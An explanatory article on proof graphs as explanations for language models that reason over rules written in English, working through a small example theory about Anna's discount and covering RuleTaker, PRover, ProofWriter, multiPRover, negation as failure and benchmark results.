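# Proof graphs as explanations for language models that reason over rules, compared with free-text and highlighted rationales

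## What does it mean for a model to reason over rules written in English?

Rule-based reasoning uses if-then rules to derive new statements from known facts. Computer programs have done this since the 1950s, but someone first had to translate the knowledge into logical notation, which remained a major obstacle for decades. With a language model, which learns from large amounts of text, a person can instead write the facts and rules in ordinary English and ask whether a statement follows from them. Some models also output a proof graph, a diagram linking the facts and rules behind the answer. To judge whether such a graph is a good explanation, a reader needs to know what the task is and how an explanation can go wrong.

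*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced the task that later work on proof graphs adopted. Its models, called RuleTakers, receive a theory (a set of facts and rules in English) and a statement, and label the statement "true" or "false". The theory changes from problem to problem, so a model has to learn to apply whatever rules it receives rather than memorise particular ones.

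### A small theory, worked by hand

Here is a theory with three facts and four rules.

- F1: Anna is young.
- F2: Anna is curious.
- F3: Anna is enrolled.
- R1: If someone is young and curious then they are a student.
- R2: If someone is a student and not employed then they get a discount.
- R3: If someone is paid then they are employed.
- R4: If someone is enrolled then they are a student.

The question is whether Anna gets a discount.

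A fact says something outright about a particular person or thing. A rule has one or more conditions after "if" and a conclusion after "then", and the conclusion holds once all the conditions hold. The word "someone" does the work of a variable. In the notation of Clark and colleagues, R1 would read:

is(?X, Young) ∧ is(?X, Curious) → is(?X, Student)

Here ?X can be anyone and ∧ means "and". Their rules contain at most one such variable, which excludes a rule like "the father of someone's father is their grandfather".

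When ?X is Anna, F1 and F2 satisfy both conditions of R1, so Anna is a student. This is an intermediate conclusion, a statement that one rule yields and another rule then uses. (F3 and R4 lead to the same conclusion.) It satisfies the first condition of R2. The second condition is that Anna is not employed, which is not stated anywhere in the theory. Only R3 could show that she is employed, but it requires that she is paid, and no fact or rule establishes that. "Anna is employed" therefore has no proof. If a statement without a proof is treated as false, which is called negation as failure, then Anna is not employed, R2 applies, and she gets the discount.

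The depth of a proof is the number of rule applications on its longest path. Proving Anna's discount takes either R1 or R4, and then R2, so the depth is 2. "Anna is young" has depth 0 because it can be looked up without applying a rule. If a statement has several proofs, Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest. They also assign a depth to statements without a proof, based on how far down the search fails. The search for "Anna is employed" fails one rule down, at R3.

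### Closed and open worlds

The discount depends on treating a statement as false because it has no proof, and whether that is allowed is a matter of convention. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement the theory does not prove counts as false. People read a railway timetable this way when they assume that no train runs at 9.15 because none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the theory neither proves nor disproves counts as unknown.

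RuleTaker used the closed-world assumption. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) regenerated the data in closed-world and open-world versions. In the open-world version, a "not" in a rule's condition holds only if the negative is stated in the theory or follows from a rule. It is neither stated nor derivable that Anna is not employed, so R2 does not apply. No rule leads to the conclusion that she does not get a discount either, so the statement is unknown.

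| Statement | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is a student | True | True |
| Anna is employed | False | Unknown |
| Anna is not employed | True | Unknown |
| Anna gets a discount | True | Unknown |

Adding the fact "Anna is not employed" makes the discount true in the open world as well. If the added fact is "Anna is paid" instead, R3 makes her employed and the discount becomes false in the closed world. It stays unknown in the open world, because losing R2 as a way to prove the discount does not prove that she gets none.

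So whether "true" is the right answer to the question about Anna depends on the convention, even though the sentences are the same. The closed world can also clash with ordinary reading. Clark and colleagues give the example of a theory that contains only the rule that if my car does not have gas, then it is not working. Their model infers that my car is not working because it cannot prove that the car has gas, whereas most people would say they had heard nothing about the state of the car.

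### The datasets

A program generated most of the RuleTaker data. It created random theories in formal logic, each with up to 16 facts and 9 rules, and a formal reasoner derived everything that followed from each theory. The program discarded contradictory theories, picked statements at each depth, balanced true and false ones, and turned everything into English with simple templates. The labels come from the formal reasoner rather than from human annotators.

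This produced five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with depth limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Questions of depth 4 appear only in the deepest set. Half the questions concern people and their attributes, as in "Bob is big", and half concern animals that chase, eat or like one another. Half of each kind includes negation. Within each dataset, no theory appears in both the training and test portions. Tafjord and colleagues later fixed some flaws in the theories with negation. For example, a few theories allowed more than one consistent assignment of true and false.

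Two further collections move away from templated English, which is monotonous. Birds-Electricity has six test sets, with 5,270 questions in all, based on theories that people wrote by hand. The birds theory is an old logic puzzle with a rule of the same form as R2: "If someone is a bird and not abnormal then they can fly." The electricity theories have between 5 and 12 rules about switches, batteries and light bulbs. For ParaRules, crowdworkers reworded the templated sentences to produce 40,000 questions about some 2,000 theories. For example, "Bob is cold" might become "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold".

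### What the accuracy figures showed

In 2020 Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, on these questions. It answered about 99% of the test questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained only on questions with proofs up to depth 3 still scored 97.6% at depth 5, but one trained only up to depth 2 scored 71.1% at depth 3 and 37.2% at depth 5.

The model trained on the deepest data made at most one mistake on each set of bird questions, but scored only 76.7% on the hardest electricity set, where a type of false statement that was very rare in training was common. Changes in wording also mattered. The same model scored 66.6% on ParaRules without training on reworded sentences, while a model that also trained on ParaRules scored 98.8%.

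Models have changed a great deal since these results. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) gave eight recent reasoning models the same kind of question in Prolog, a logic programming language, without negation. All eight were close to perfect at shallow depths, but most approached chance beyond depth 10, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 67% at depth 20. Part of this decline comes from longer inputs, since the programs at depth 22 contain roughly 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts. When the researchers varied depth at a fixed input length for four of the models, they found that both depth and length made the task harder.

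### Why "true" is not enough

Clark and colleagues left open whether their model was "reasoning". They claimed that its answers matched those of a formal reasoner, which is a claim about inputs and outputs. Such a match can be weak evidence of reasoning. One of their models, trained only on depth-0 questions, scored 100% on those questions but 11.2% at depth 5, far below chance. It had learned to answer "false" to any positive statement that the theory did not contain outright, and the answer to most of the deep questions was "true". Testing it only at depth 0 would not have distinguished this habit from the ability to reason.

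They also ran a more direct check on the model with 99% accuracy. They took true statements from theories without negation and deleted, one at a time, the sentences that every proof of the statement needed. The answer should then change to "false". It did so in 81% of cases. In the other 19% the model went on answering "true" to something that no longer followed. (In the theory about Anna only R2 is indispensable in this sense, because R1 and R4 can stand in for each other.)

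Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) took the objection further in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They used BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, and a simple class of problems without negation. They first constructed a set of parameters that solves these problems perfectly, proving that BERT has the capacity to do so. Then they trained the model in the usual way on examples drawn by one of two methods. The first picks facts and rules and then works out the answers, while the second picks the answers and then looks for facts and rules to fit. Each method can produce every problem in the class. A model trained and tested on the second kind of example scored 99% or more at every depth, but on the first kind it scored 66.9% at depth 1 and 53.0% at depth 2. The laws of logic were the same in both samples, so the model must have learned something other than those laws.

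Part of what the model learned was probably statistical. In a theory without negation, an extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a long list of rules is a hint that the answer is "true". Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless such regularities and that no one can remove them all from the training data.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of up to 128 one-condition rules, and most of the models stayed close to perfect. These scores are a weaker counterweight to the Prolog results than they appear, because the right answer to every one of those chain questions is "True". A model that always answered "True" would get full marks, so the scores alone can't show whether a model used deduction. When the researchers added a premise that contradicted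 the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as right, the models without special training in reasoning scored close to zero. Some of those failures may come from the instructions, since the prompt did not say which label to use for a contradiction.

Similarly, a reader who sees only "true" next to the question about Anna can't tell whether the answer rests on R1 and R2, on R4 and R2, or on the length of the theory. Tafjord and colleagues called bare labels "limiting" for this reason and argued that a system should also produce a proof so that people can verify its conclusions.

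### Correct, valid, faithful, plausible

Suppose the model answers "true" and adds an explanation of any form. We can then ask four questions, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another.

Whether the answer is correct depends only on the theory and the convention. Under the closed-world convention, Anna gets the discount, so "true" is correct even if the model guessed.

An explanation is valid if every step follows from its inputs by the stated rule. "Anna is young, so by R1 she is a student" is invalid, because R1 also requires that she is curious. Anna is still a student, and a correct answer can easily come with an invalid explanation. Al-Negheimish and colleagues looked at the 84 depth-22 queries that GPT-5.5 had correctly called unprovable. Each program lacked one particular fact, and the model's reasoning summary identified it in only 34 cases. In 21 cases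 the summary identified a different fact as missing, one that the program could prove. The rest were vague or gave no reasoning. GPT-5.5 itself did most of this sorting, with a manual check of a tenth of the problems, and OpenAI releases only summaries of the model's reasoning, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution.

The standard reference for the other two questions is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever some rule ends in the words of the question, and then prints a valid proof from F3, R4 and R2. The answer is correct, but the proof is unfaithful, since the model would still answer "true" if we deleted all three facts about Anna.

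An explanation is plausible if it can convince a human reader. "Anna is a student, and students get discounts" sounds fine to a hurried reader, even though it skips the condition about employment. Conversely, some readers will find the valid proof implausible, because it assumes Anna has no job if nobody mentions one.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. They also warn against two ways of measuring faithfulness. Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human-provided correct answers rewards the model for showing what it should have done, but a faithful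 explanation of a mistake would have to show the mistake. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful and prefer to ask how faithful it is, for which models and on which inputs. In the case of Anna's discount, a careful reader can check that the proof through R4 is valid just by reading it, but finding out whether the model relied on that proof requires experiments on the model.

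## What does a proof graph contain?

The proof through R4 is short enough to read at a glance when written in sentences, but longer proofs are harder to follow, and a program can't easily check prose. A proof graph presents the same argument as nodes (mainly the facts and rules) and edges (arrows that show what each rule uses). PRover and ProofWriter, two systems that output such graphs, define them differently. The main difference is that ProofWriter, unlike PRover, gives a separate node to each statement that a rule yields but the theory does not contain, such as "Anna is a student".

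### PRover's graphs

Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PRover*, trained the first model to output proof graphs along with its answers to the RuleTaker questions. They define a proof as a set of nodes N and a set of edges E. If F is the set of facts in the theory and R the set of rules, then:

N ⊆ F ∪ R ∪ {NAF} and E ⊆ N × N

Each node is a fact, a rule or a NAF node, which represents the proof's use of negation as failure. An edge from a fact or NAF node to a rule means that the rule uses it. An edge from one rule to another means that the second rule uses what the first produced. No edge may end at a fact, and the graph must be connected.

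The proof of Anna's discount through R1 has four edges: F1→R1, F2→R1, R1→R2 and NAF→R2. The proof through R4 has three: F3→R4, R4→R2 and NAF→R2. Neither proof includes R3, although it is the rule that could have shown that Anna is employed.

If the theory contains a statement, its proof is a single node with no edges, so the graph for "Anna is young" is F1. A false statement can also have a proof graph. "Anna is not a student" is false, and the graph that supports this answer is F3→R4, which also supports the answer "true" for "Anna is a student". A reader therefore needs to see the question and answer with the graph to know what it proves.

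When neither the statement nor its opposite follows from the theory, PRover's data contains a failed proof, which is the shallowest failed branch of the search. For "Anna is employed", that branch goes through R3. ProofWriter outputs "None" in such cases.

### ProofWriter's graphs

Tafjord and colleagues define a proof as a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. Each edge runs either from a fact to a rule whose condition it helps satisfy or from a rule to a fact that follows from it, so facts and rules alternate along every branch. "Fact" here covers the facts in the theory, the negated statements that the proof assumes by negation as failure, and the conclusions of rules.

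In this form, the proof through R1 has six edges:

- F1 → R1
- F2 → R1
- R1 → "Anna is a student"
- "Anna is a student" → R2
- "Anna is not employed" → R2
- R2 → "Anna gets a discount"

For the proof through R4, we replace the first three edges with F3 → R4 and R4 → "Anna is a student".

ProofWriter generates text, so it has to write the graph as a line of characters. In the notation of Tafjord and colleagues, the proof through R1 looks like this:

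`# rule2%conc1 & # rule1%conc2 & fact1 fact2 naf1 ; with conc1: Anna gets a discount. ; conc2: Anna is a student. ; naf1: Anna is not employed.`

The sign % ties a rule to its conclusion, & joins two conditions, and # is a backward arrow, meaning that the rule and conclusion right after it follow from whatever comes next. Both & and # come before the things they connect (Polish notation), which makes brackets unnecessary. Reading from the left, rule2 yields conc1 from conc2 and naf1, and rule1 yields conc2 from fact1 and fact2. Labels beginning with "conc" and "naf" refer to sentences that are not in the theory, so the part after "with" spells them out.

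In its actual output, the model labels every sentence of the theory, whether fact or rule, with "sent" plus a number, and it uses @ instead of % and "int" instead of "conc".

### What a reader loses without the conclusions

Tafjord and colleagues print one output that proves "the lion is not nice" in five rule applications. Without the intermediate conclusions, the proof is the chain 19→5→17→8→7, and the reader has to work out what each rule produced. The tiger chases the lion, so by rule 19 it is big, and by rule 5 it visits the dog. Because the tiger chases the lion and visits the dog, it also chases the dog by rule 17, and so by rule 8 it is not red. The lion visits the tiger, which is not red, so by rule 7 the lion is not nice. The first four conclusions are about the tiger and the last is about the lion, but the rule numbers alone don't show where the subject changes.

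A proof that uses the same rule twice causes a greater difficulty. Suppose we add a rule R5, "If Anna is a student then Ben is enrolled", to Anna's theory and ask whether Ben is a student. Anna is enrolled, so she is a student by R4. Ben is then enrolled by R5, so he is a student by R4 again. This argument is valid, but PRover's graphs have only one node for each rule, however often the proof applies it, so the edges are F3→R4, R4→R5 and R5→R4. The two rules seem to depend on each other, and the graph has no final node where the reader could find the conclusion.

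Saha and colleagues point out that one of their own example proofs has edges in both directions between two rules, which also happen to be called R4 and R5. In a correct proof this can happen only if at least one of the rules is applied to more than one individual, since applying it again to the same individual would just repeat its conclusion. ProofWriter's form removes the apparent circle by writing R4 twice, each time with its own conclusion:

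F3 → R4 → "Anna is a student" → R5 → "Ben is enrolled" → R4 → "Ben is a student"

PRover also merges all of a proof's assumptions into a single NAF node, because the dataset gives them the same label. If R2 required that a student be neither employed nor suspended, the graph would contain only one edge, NAF→R2, for the two assumptions. ProofWriter would label them naf1 and naf2 and write out both.

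Both kinds of graph depend on how the theory is divided into sentences. In ParaRules, the collection that crowdworkers reworded, a passage often combines all the theory's facts about one person, and Saha and colleagues treat each passage as one node. If Anna's theory began "Young, curious Anna has just enrolled", the proofs through R1 and R4 would start from the same node. The reader would need to look at the rule to see which part of the sentence each proof used.

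### Why one answer can have many proofs

Anna's discount has two proofs because two rules lead to "Anna is a student". To count any statement's proofs, we start with one if the theory contains the statement and zero if it doesn't. For each rule that yields the statement, we multiply the numbers of proofs of the rule's conditions and add the product to the total. This count leaves out circular proofs and treats a negation-as-failure step as one proof. For "Anna is a student", R1 contributes 1 × 1 and R4 contributes 1, which makes 2. For the discount, R2 contributes 2 × 1, which is also 2.

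The number of possible proofs grows quickly because the alternatives for each statement multiply. A proof that needs twelve separate statements, each with two proofs, can be built in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. Tafjord and colleagues report more than 3,000 possible proofs for some questions in their deepest dataset.

Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, found that about 87% of the questions in the training part of the deepest RuleTaker dataset have a single proof. The number of proofs per question ranges from 1 to 1,350, with a mean of 1.45 and a median of 1. The share of questions with more than one proof rises from 7.2% at depth 0 to 23.1% at depth 5. Even a depth-0 question can have several proofs, because a fact stated in the theory may also follow from its rules.

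Most work on these datasets has nevertheless dealt with one proof at a time. When a training question has several proofs, ProofWriter learns from one of the shortest, picked at random. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) even lists RuleTaker and ProofWriter as datasets with one proof per question, which does not match the counts above. Some newer datasets deliberately include alternative proofs. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a set of 1,379 problems in higher-order logic, has an average of 192 derivations per problem, so that a correct proof is not marked wrong just because it differs from a single stored one.

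### Generating several proofs

multiPRover is an extension of PRover that outputs a set of proof graphs. PRover decides for each fact, rule and possible edge whether it belongs in the proof. The simplest way to get more proofs out of it is to train it on all of them and take its three best guesses for every question. Saha and colleagues tried this and found that only 33% of the resulting proofs were correct. Most questions have just one proof, so the second and third guesses were bound to be wrong.

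They then built two models that also learn how many proofs to give, up to three, which is enough for 98% of the questions. The multilabel version predicts at once, for every node and edge, which of the three proofs it belongs to, and leaves unneeded proofs empty. The iterative version generates one proof, uses it as input for the next, and stops when it produces an empty graph.

Training either model raises a problem of order. Suppose the dataset lists Anna's proof through R1 before the one through R4, and the model outputs the same two proofs the other way round. Comparing them position by position would count both as mistakes. Saha and colleagues therefore pair the generated proofs with the gold proofs in whichever way gives the smallest total error, and train on that error:

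L = min over π of Σᵢ [ node error(i, π(i)) + edge error(i, π(i)) ]

Here π pairs each generated proof i with a gold proof π(i). The loss is called a Hungarian loss, after the algorithm that finds the best pairing. When proofs were compared in a fixed order instead, the share of validation questions with the right answer and exactly the right set of proofs fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

| Model | Generated proofs that are correct | Gold proofs found | Answer and full set of proofs correct |
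|---|---|---|---|
| PRover, one proof | 87.1% | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| PRover, always three proofs | 33.3% | 86.7% | 0% |
| multiPRover, multilabel | 87.2% | 87.3% | 83.8% |
| multiPRover, iterative | 89.1% | 89.0% | 85.5% |

These test results are from 2021, and the gains are smaller than they might seem. A perfect model that gave only one proof per question would find 92% of the gold proofs by this measure, more than the iterative model did. PRover can find the full set only when a question has a single proof, so all of its 81.2% comes from those questions. If the iterative model did at least as well on them, its extra 4.3 points mean that it found the full set for at most about a third of the questions with several proofs. It also did slightly better than PRover on the Birds-Electricity questions, which all have one proof, so part of its advantage probably doesn't come from finding alternative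 proofs.

Newer models still have difficulty finding alternative proofs. Wu and colleagues built 900 problems with 2 to 19 proofs each and asked models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, for as many independent proofs as they could find. The models were reasonably good at finding one proof, but they tended to settle on one route early and missed more alternatives as the proofs got deeper. Failed proofs often included an intermediate statement that the model had made up to reach the conclusion.

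### What a second proof adds

Wu and colleagues count a set of premises as a proof only if it is minimal, meaning that the conclusion no longer follows if any premise is removed. Every sentence in the proof through R1 is therefore necessary to that proof. But Anna would still get the discount if she were not curious, because she is enrolled. A reader who sees only this proof could easily infer that her discount depends on her curiosity.

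The table shows what happens to the two proofs, under the closed-world assumption, when the theory changes.

| Change to the theory | Proof through R1 | Proof through R4 | Discount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "Anna is curious" | Fails | Holds | Yes |
| Delete "Anna is enrolled" | Holds | Fails | Yes |
| Delete both | Fails | Fails | No |
| Delete R2 | Fails | Fails | No |
| Add "Anna is paid" | Fails | Fails | No |

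The discount depends on R2 and on the assumption that Anna is not employed, because both proofs use them, but no single fact about her is necessary. A second proof therefore does not protect against an error in a part it shares with the first, and shared parts are common. In the deepest RuleTaker dataset, about 75% of the questions with four proofs have at least one node and one edge that appear in all four.

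How much a reader can infer also depends on whether the list of proofs is complete. In a theory without negation, one proof that does not use a fact shows that the answer does not need it. To show that a fact is necessary, the reader needs every proof, because a missing one might not use it. multiPRover gives at most three proofs, so if a question has hundreds, a fact that appears in all three may still be unnecessary. With negation, the answer may need a fact even when one of its proofs does not use it. If the theory also contained the rule "If someone is not enrolled then they are employed", deleting "Anna is enrolled" would make her employed, and the proof through R1 would fail even though it does not use the deleted fact.

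## What does a negation-as-failure step claim?

That last complication comes from the negation-as-failure step. The other starting points of Anna's proofs are sentences that a reader can find in the theory, but "Anna is not employed" does not appear there. It is in the proof because a search found no proof that she is employed, and a reader has to check the whole theory to confirm this.

### A failed search as a premise

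The standard account of this step comes from *Negation as Failure* (1978) by Keith Clark, who is not the Peter Clark who worked on RuleTaker. The paper describes a program that answers queries to a logical database, with an extra inference rule that lets it conclude "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. We used this rule to conclude that Anna is not employed, since the only possible proof that she is employed goes through R3 and fails there.

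In ordinary logic this step would be a mistake, since the three facts and four rules are consistent with Anna having a job. Clark justified it by assuming that a database's rules are meant to be complete, as a list of the ways to become employed usually is. He wrote this assumption out as a "completed" database and proved that every negative statement his rule yields follows from it by ordinary logic.

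Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 5.6*, describe how to construct the completion. We collect all the rules for a statement and replace "if" with "if and only if", and a statement with no rules or facts behind it becomes false. Anna's theory then includes these lines:

- Anna is a student if and only if she is enrolled, or young and curious.
- Anna is employed if and only if she is paid.
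- Anna is not paid.
- Anna gets a discount if and only if she is a student and not employed.

It now follows by ordinary logic that Anna is not employed. But the line about employment is stronger than R3, and the line about pay has no counterpart in the theory. The step "Anna is not employed" therefore involves two claims. The first is that the theory contains no proof that she is employed, which a patient reader can check. The second is that the theory covers every way she could be employed. Searching the theory cannot confirm this, because it depends on what the theory's author knew and meant.

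### The rule that the graph leaves out

R3 is the only rule that could overturn this assumption, but neither of Anna's proof graphs includes it. This is a problem when the theory changes.

Anna loses the discount when we add "Anna is paid", as we did earlier. Yet a reader who compares the old graph of the proof through R4 with the new theory will find every sentence it cites (F3, R4 and R2) unchanged. The assumption is now false, but the graph doesn't show that R3 is the rule to check.

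Adding sentences to a theory cannot invalidate a valid proof that doesn't use negation as failure, because the proof's premises are still in the theory. Logicians call this kind of reasoning monotonic. Negation as failure is non-monotonic, since a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. A proof that uses it holds only for the exact theory it came from, and someone has to check it again whenever the theory grows.

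A graph could show more of the failed search. Poole and Mackworth give a procedure that concludes "not h" only after it has found, for every rule with the conclusion h, at least one condition that fails. For Anna it runs as follows:

1. No fact or rule yields "Anna is paid", so she is not paid.
2. R3 is the only rule that yields "Anna is employed", and its condition fails, so she is not employed.
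3. Anna is a student and not employed, so R2 gives her the discount.

A graph of these steps would include R3, so a reader who later learned that Anna is paid could see at once what this affects. But such graphs would quickly grow large, because proving a statement requires only one rule that works, while proving its negation by failure requires showing that every rule for it fails. If the theory had ten rules about employment, the graph would have to include all ten, each with a condition that fails. The reader would still need to search the theory to check that there was no eleventh. For this reason, Tafjord and colleagues could check open-world proofs completely step by step, but closed-world proofs only in part.

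### When the search goes in circles

"The search failed" and "no proof exists" do not always mean the same thing, though they have so far. Suppose we add the reasonable rule "If someone is employed then they are paid". To prove that Anna is employed, we need to prove that she is paid, which in turn requires proving that she is employed. No proof exists, because a proof has to start from facts. But a program that only works backwards through the rules will repeat this loop forever and never report a failure.

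The completed database doesn't settle whether Anna is employed either. It contains "Anna is employed if and only if she is paid" and "Anna is paid if and only if she is employed", which are consistent with her being both or neither. Under the closed-world assumption, however, Anna is not employed, because nothing proves that she is.

Loops that pass through a "not" cause a more serious problem. Replace R3 with these two rules:

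- If Anna is not a volunteer then she is employed.
- If Anna is not employed then she is a volunteer.

If we assume that Anna is employed, the second rule does not apply. Nothing then makes her a volunteer, so she is employed by the first rule, as we assumed. Assuming instead that she is a volunteer is just as consistent. She gets the discount only in the second case, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

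To avoid this, designers of datasets and databases often require theories to be stratified, meaning that no statement may depend on its own negation, either directly or through a chain of rules. The statements in a stratified theory can be arranged in layers so that each rule's conclusion is at least as high as its ordinary conditions and higher than any condition under a "not". In Anna's original theory, the discount goes in the second layer because R2 contains "not employed", and everything else can go in the first. A program finishes the first layer before it tries R2, so by then it has found any proof that Anna is employed. The two rules about volunteering can't be layered this way, because "employed" would have to be both above and below "volunteer".

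### Three faults in the RuleTaker data

The RuleTaker theories were supposed to be stratified and to follow the other conventions of Datalog, a logic language for databases. Tafjord and colleagues found that some theories with negation broke Datalog's conventions in one of three ways.

Some theories contained negated facts, such as "Bob is not red", or rules with negated conclusions. In a closed world these are redundant, because Bob already counts as not red if nothing proves that he is red. If something does prove it, the negated fact contradicts the rest of the theory. Negated facts and conclusions could also make proof graphs ambiguous, because a proof could support "Bob is not red" either by citing the sentence or by negation as failure.

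Other theories had a rule in which "someone" appeared only under a "not", as in "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy." R2 also contains a "not", but its first condition limits the search to students. Without such a limit, the result depends on which people the theory mentions. For example, the rule "If someone is not enrolled then Anna gets a discount" has no effect while Anna is the only person in the theory. If we add the fact "Ben is tall", Anna gets a discount because Ben is not provably enrolled, even though the new fact has nothing to do with enrollment.

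The third fault was a bug in the program that checked for stratification. It let through a few theories with the same problem as the rules about volunteering.

Tafjord and colleagues generated new theories without these faults, keeping the same mix of facts, rules and conditions. Their open-world version is also stratified, but it keeps the negated facts and conclusions, which carry information there. They describe the faults as occasional, so the repairs probably make little difference to earlier scores. However, PRover's published results come from the original data, which Tafjord and colleagues also used to compare the two systems.

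### One node or several

PRover merges a proof's assumptions into a single NAF node, which can make them harder for a reader to identify. *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which a theory describes an electric circuit with a battery and a metal wire, and it follows that current runs through the circuit. The proof assumes that the battery is not flat and that the circuit does not have a switch, neither of which the theory states. ProofWriter's notation can include both assumptions as sentences, so a reader could object to either. In PRover's notation, which Sun and colleagues also use for their own model, the assumptions appear only as arrows from NAF to two of the rules, and a reader would have to read those rules to find out what the proof assumes.

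The NAF node also caused a technical problem for PRover because it has no words. The model represents each fact or rule as a vector, a list of numbers, by averaging the vectors of its words. A classifier then decides whether the fact or rule belongs in the proof. Saha and colleagues reasoned that what can't be proved depends on everything that can, so they computed the NAF node's vector from the language model's summary of the whole input.

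When PRover was trained with a random vector for the NAF node instead of a learned one, the share of questions in the deepest dataset with both the right answer and exactly the right proof fell from 87.1% to 81.7%. The share with the right answer did not fall. It was 99.3% with the learned vector and 99.5% without it. The learned vector evidently helped PRover construct proofs but not answer questions.

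On depth-5 questions, the full model was right 95% of the time about whether the proof needed the NAF node. This score is good, but the test is fairly undemanding because PRover does not have to specify the assumption behind the node. A model could correctly include NAF in the proof of Anna's discount without identifying that the assumption concerns her employment.

### Statements with no proof at all

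Negation as failure can also decide the answer to the question itself, as with "Anna is employed". For such questions, PRover's data contains a failed branch of the search, and ProofWriter outputs "None".

The failed branch is at least informative when there is only one. Suppose the theory also contained the rule "If someone runs a shop then they are employed". The answer "false" would then depend on both rules failing, but a graph with a single failed branch would show only one failure. A reader could check that branch and find it correct without learning that Anna could also be employed under the other rule.

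"None" explains even less. One version of ProofWriter derives everything it can from the theory, one rule application at a time, and then looks for the question and its opposite among the results. If it finds neither, the answer depends on the convention and the wording, but the proof is always "None". For "Anna is employed" it would be "None" even if the theory never mentioned employment, although a reader might like to know that R3 is only one fact away from applying. (As a separate task, Tafjord and colleagues trained ProofWriter to name missing facts of this kind.)

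Oddly, ProofWriter gives "Anna is not employed" its own node when it is a premise in the proof of her discount, but no graph when it is the question.

Such questions are common in the data. The deepest test set has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5 and another 8,000 without a proof, for which "None" counts as the correct proof. The step-by-step version of ProofWriter got 95.4% of all proofs right in the closed-world data, with 99.7% right for the "None" cases and about 92.4% for the questions that have a proof.

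### Four readings of "not"

Stratification keeps loops through negation out of the datasets, but the rules people write for benefits or medical diagnosis may contain them. Logicians have proposed several ways to interpret "not" in such cases. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether language models can follow a particular interpretation when the prompt names it. Its benchmark, NAF-Bench, covers four interpretations.

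SLDNF is close to what Prolog does. It searches backwards from the question and concludes "not P" when the search for P fails. If the rules loop through negation, the search may never end.

The well-founded reading has a third value, "undefined", for statements that the facts and rules cannot settle because they depend on such a loop.

The other two readings use stable models. To test whether a set of statements is a stable model, we delete every rule that has a "not" in front of a member of the set, then delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The set is stable if we can now derive exactly the statements in it. Take the two rules about volunteering and the set that contains only "Anna is employed". We delete the rule with "not employed" and remove the "not" condition from the other rule, which then lets us derive "Anna is employed", so the set is stable. The set that contains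 only "Anna is a volunteer" is stable for the same reason. The set with both statements is not stable, because we delete both rules and can derive nothing. The credulous reading accepts a statement if it is in at least one stable model, and the skeptical reading accepts it if it is in all of them.

The table applies the four readings to small examples. For the badge example, we add one rule that employed people have a badge and another that volunteers have one.

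| Question | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Anna a student? (original theory) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is Anna employed? (volunteering rules) | Yes | No | Undefined | Never ends |
| Does Anna have a badge? (volunteering rules) | Yes | Yes | Undefined | Never ends |
| Is Anna employed? (only rule: "If Anna is not employed then she is employed") | No | Yes | Undefined | Never ends |

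The "yes" in the last row follows from the definition, though it looks wrong. That rule has no stable model, so every stable model trivially contains the statement.

All four readings agree on acyclic programs, in which no statement depends on itself. Anna's original theory is acyclic, so "Anna is not employed" means the same thing in her proof under every reading. If a theory contained loops through negation, a label such as "naf1" would be ambiguous, and the graph would also have to specify the reading.

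### How well models follow them

Bao and colleagues generated 120 programs for their main test, 30 for each pattern in the table above. The loops in these programs had three or four rules, more than in the examples above. Solvers computed the correct answer to every program under every reading, and the researchers then translated the programs into English. They asked six models about each program once under each reading and once with no reading specified. The models chose from "definitely yes", "definitely no" and "cannot be determined".

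The table gives the percentage of correct answers under each named reading. The last column gives the percentage of problems on which the model's answer changed in a further test, which presented each problem with its rules in four different orders. The order of the rules does not affect the correct answer.

| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF | Changed with rule order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
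| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 | 67 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 | 64 |

The bottom three are open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap reflects their age and size as well as the task's difficulty. On a separate public test set from the same project, the newer open-weight model Gemma4-31B scored between 78% and 100% on the four readings.

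The perfect scores also come from programs of only one size. All 120 have depth 8 and width 4 on the benchmark's own scales, and Bao and colleagues did not test Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or o4-mini on larger ones. They varied the size for the three open-weight models and found no steady decline, but those models already made many mistakes on small programs.

Choosing between readings was clearly the difficulty for two of the open-weight models. Llama3-8B scored 78% and DeepSeek-R1 81% on programs without loops, where all readings agree, but they scored between 30% and 52% on programs of the same size that had loops. Qwen2.5-coder did about equally well on both.

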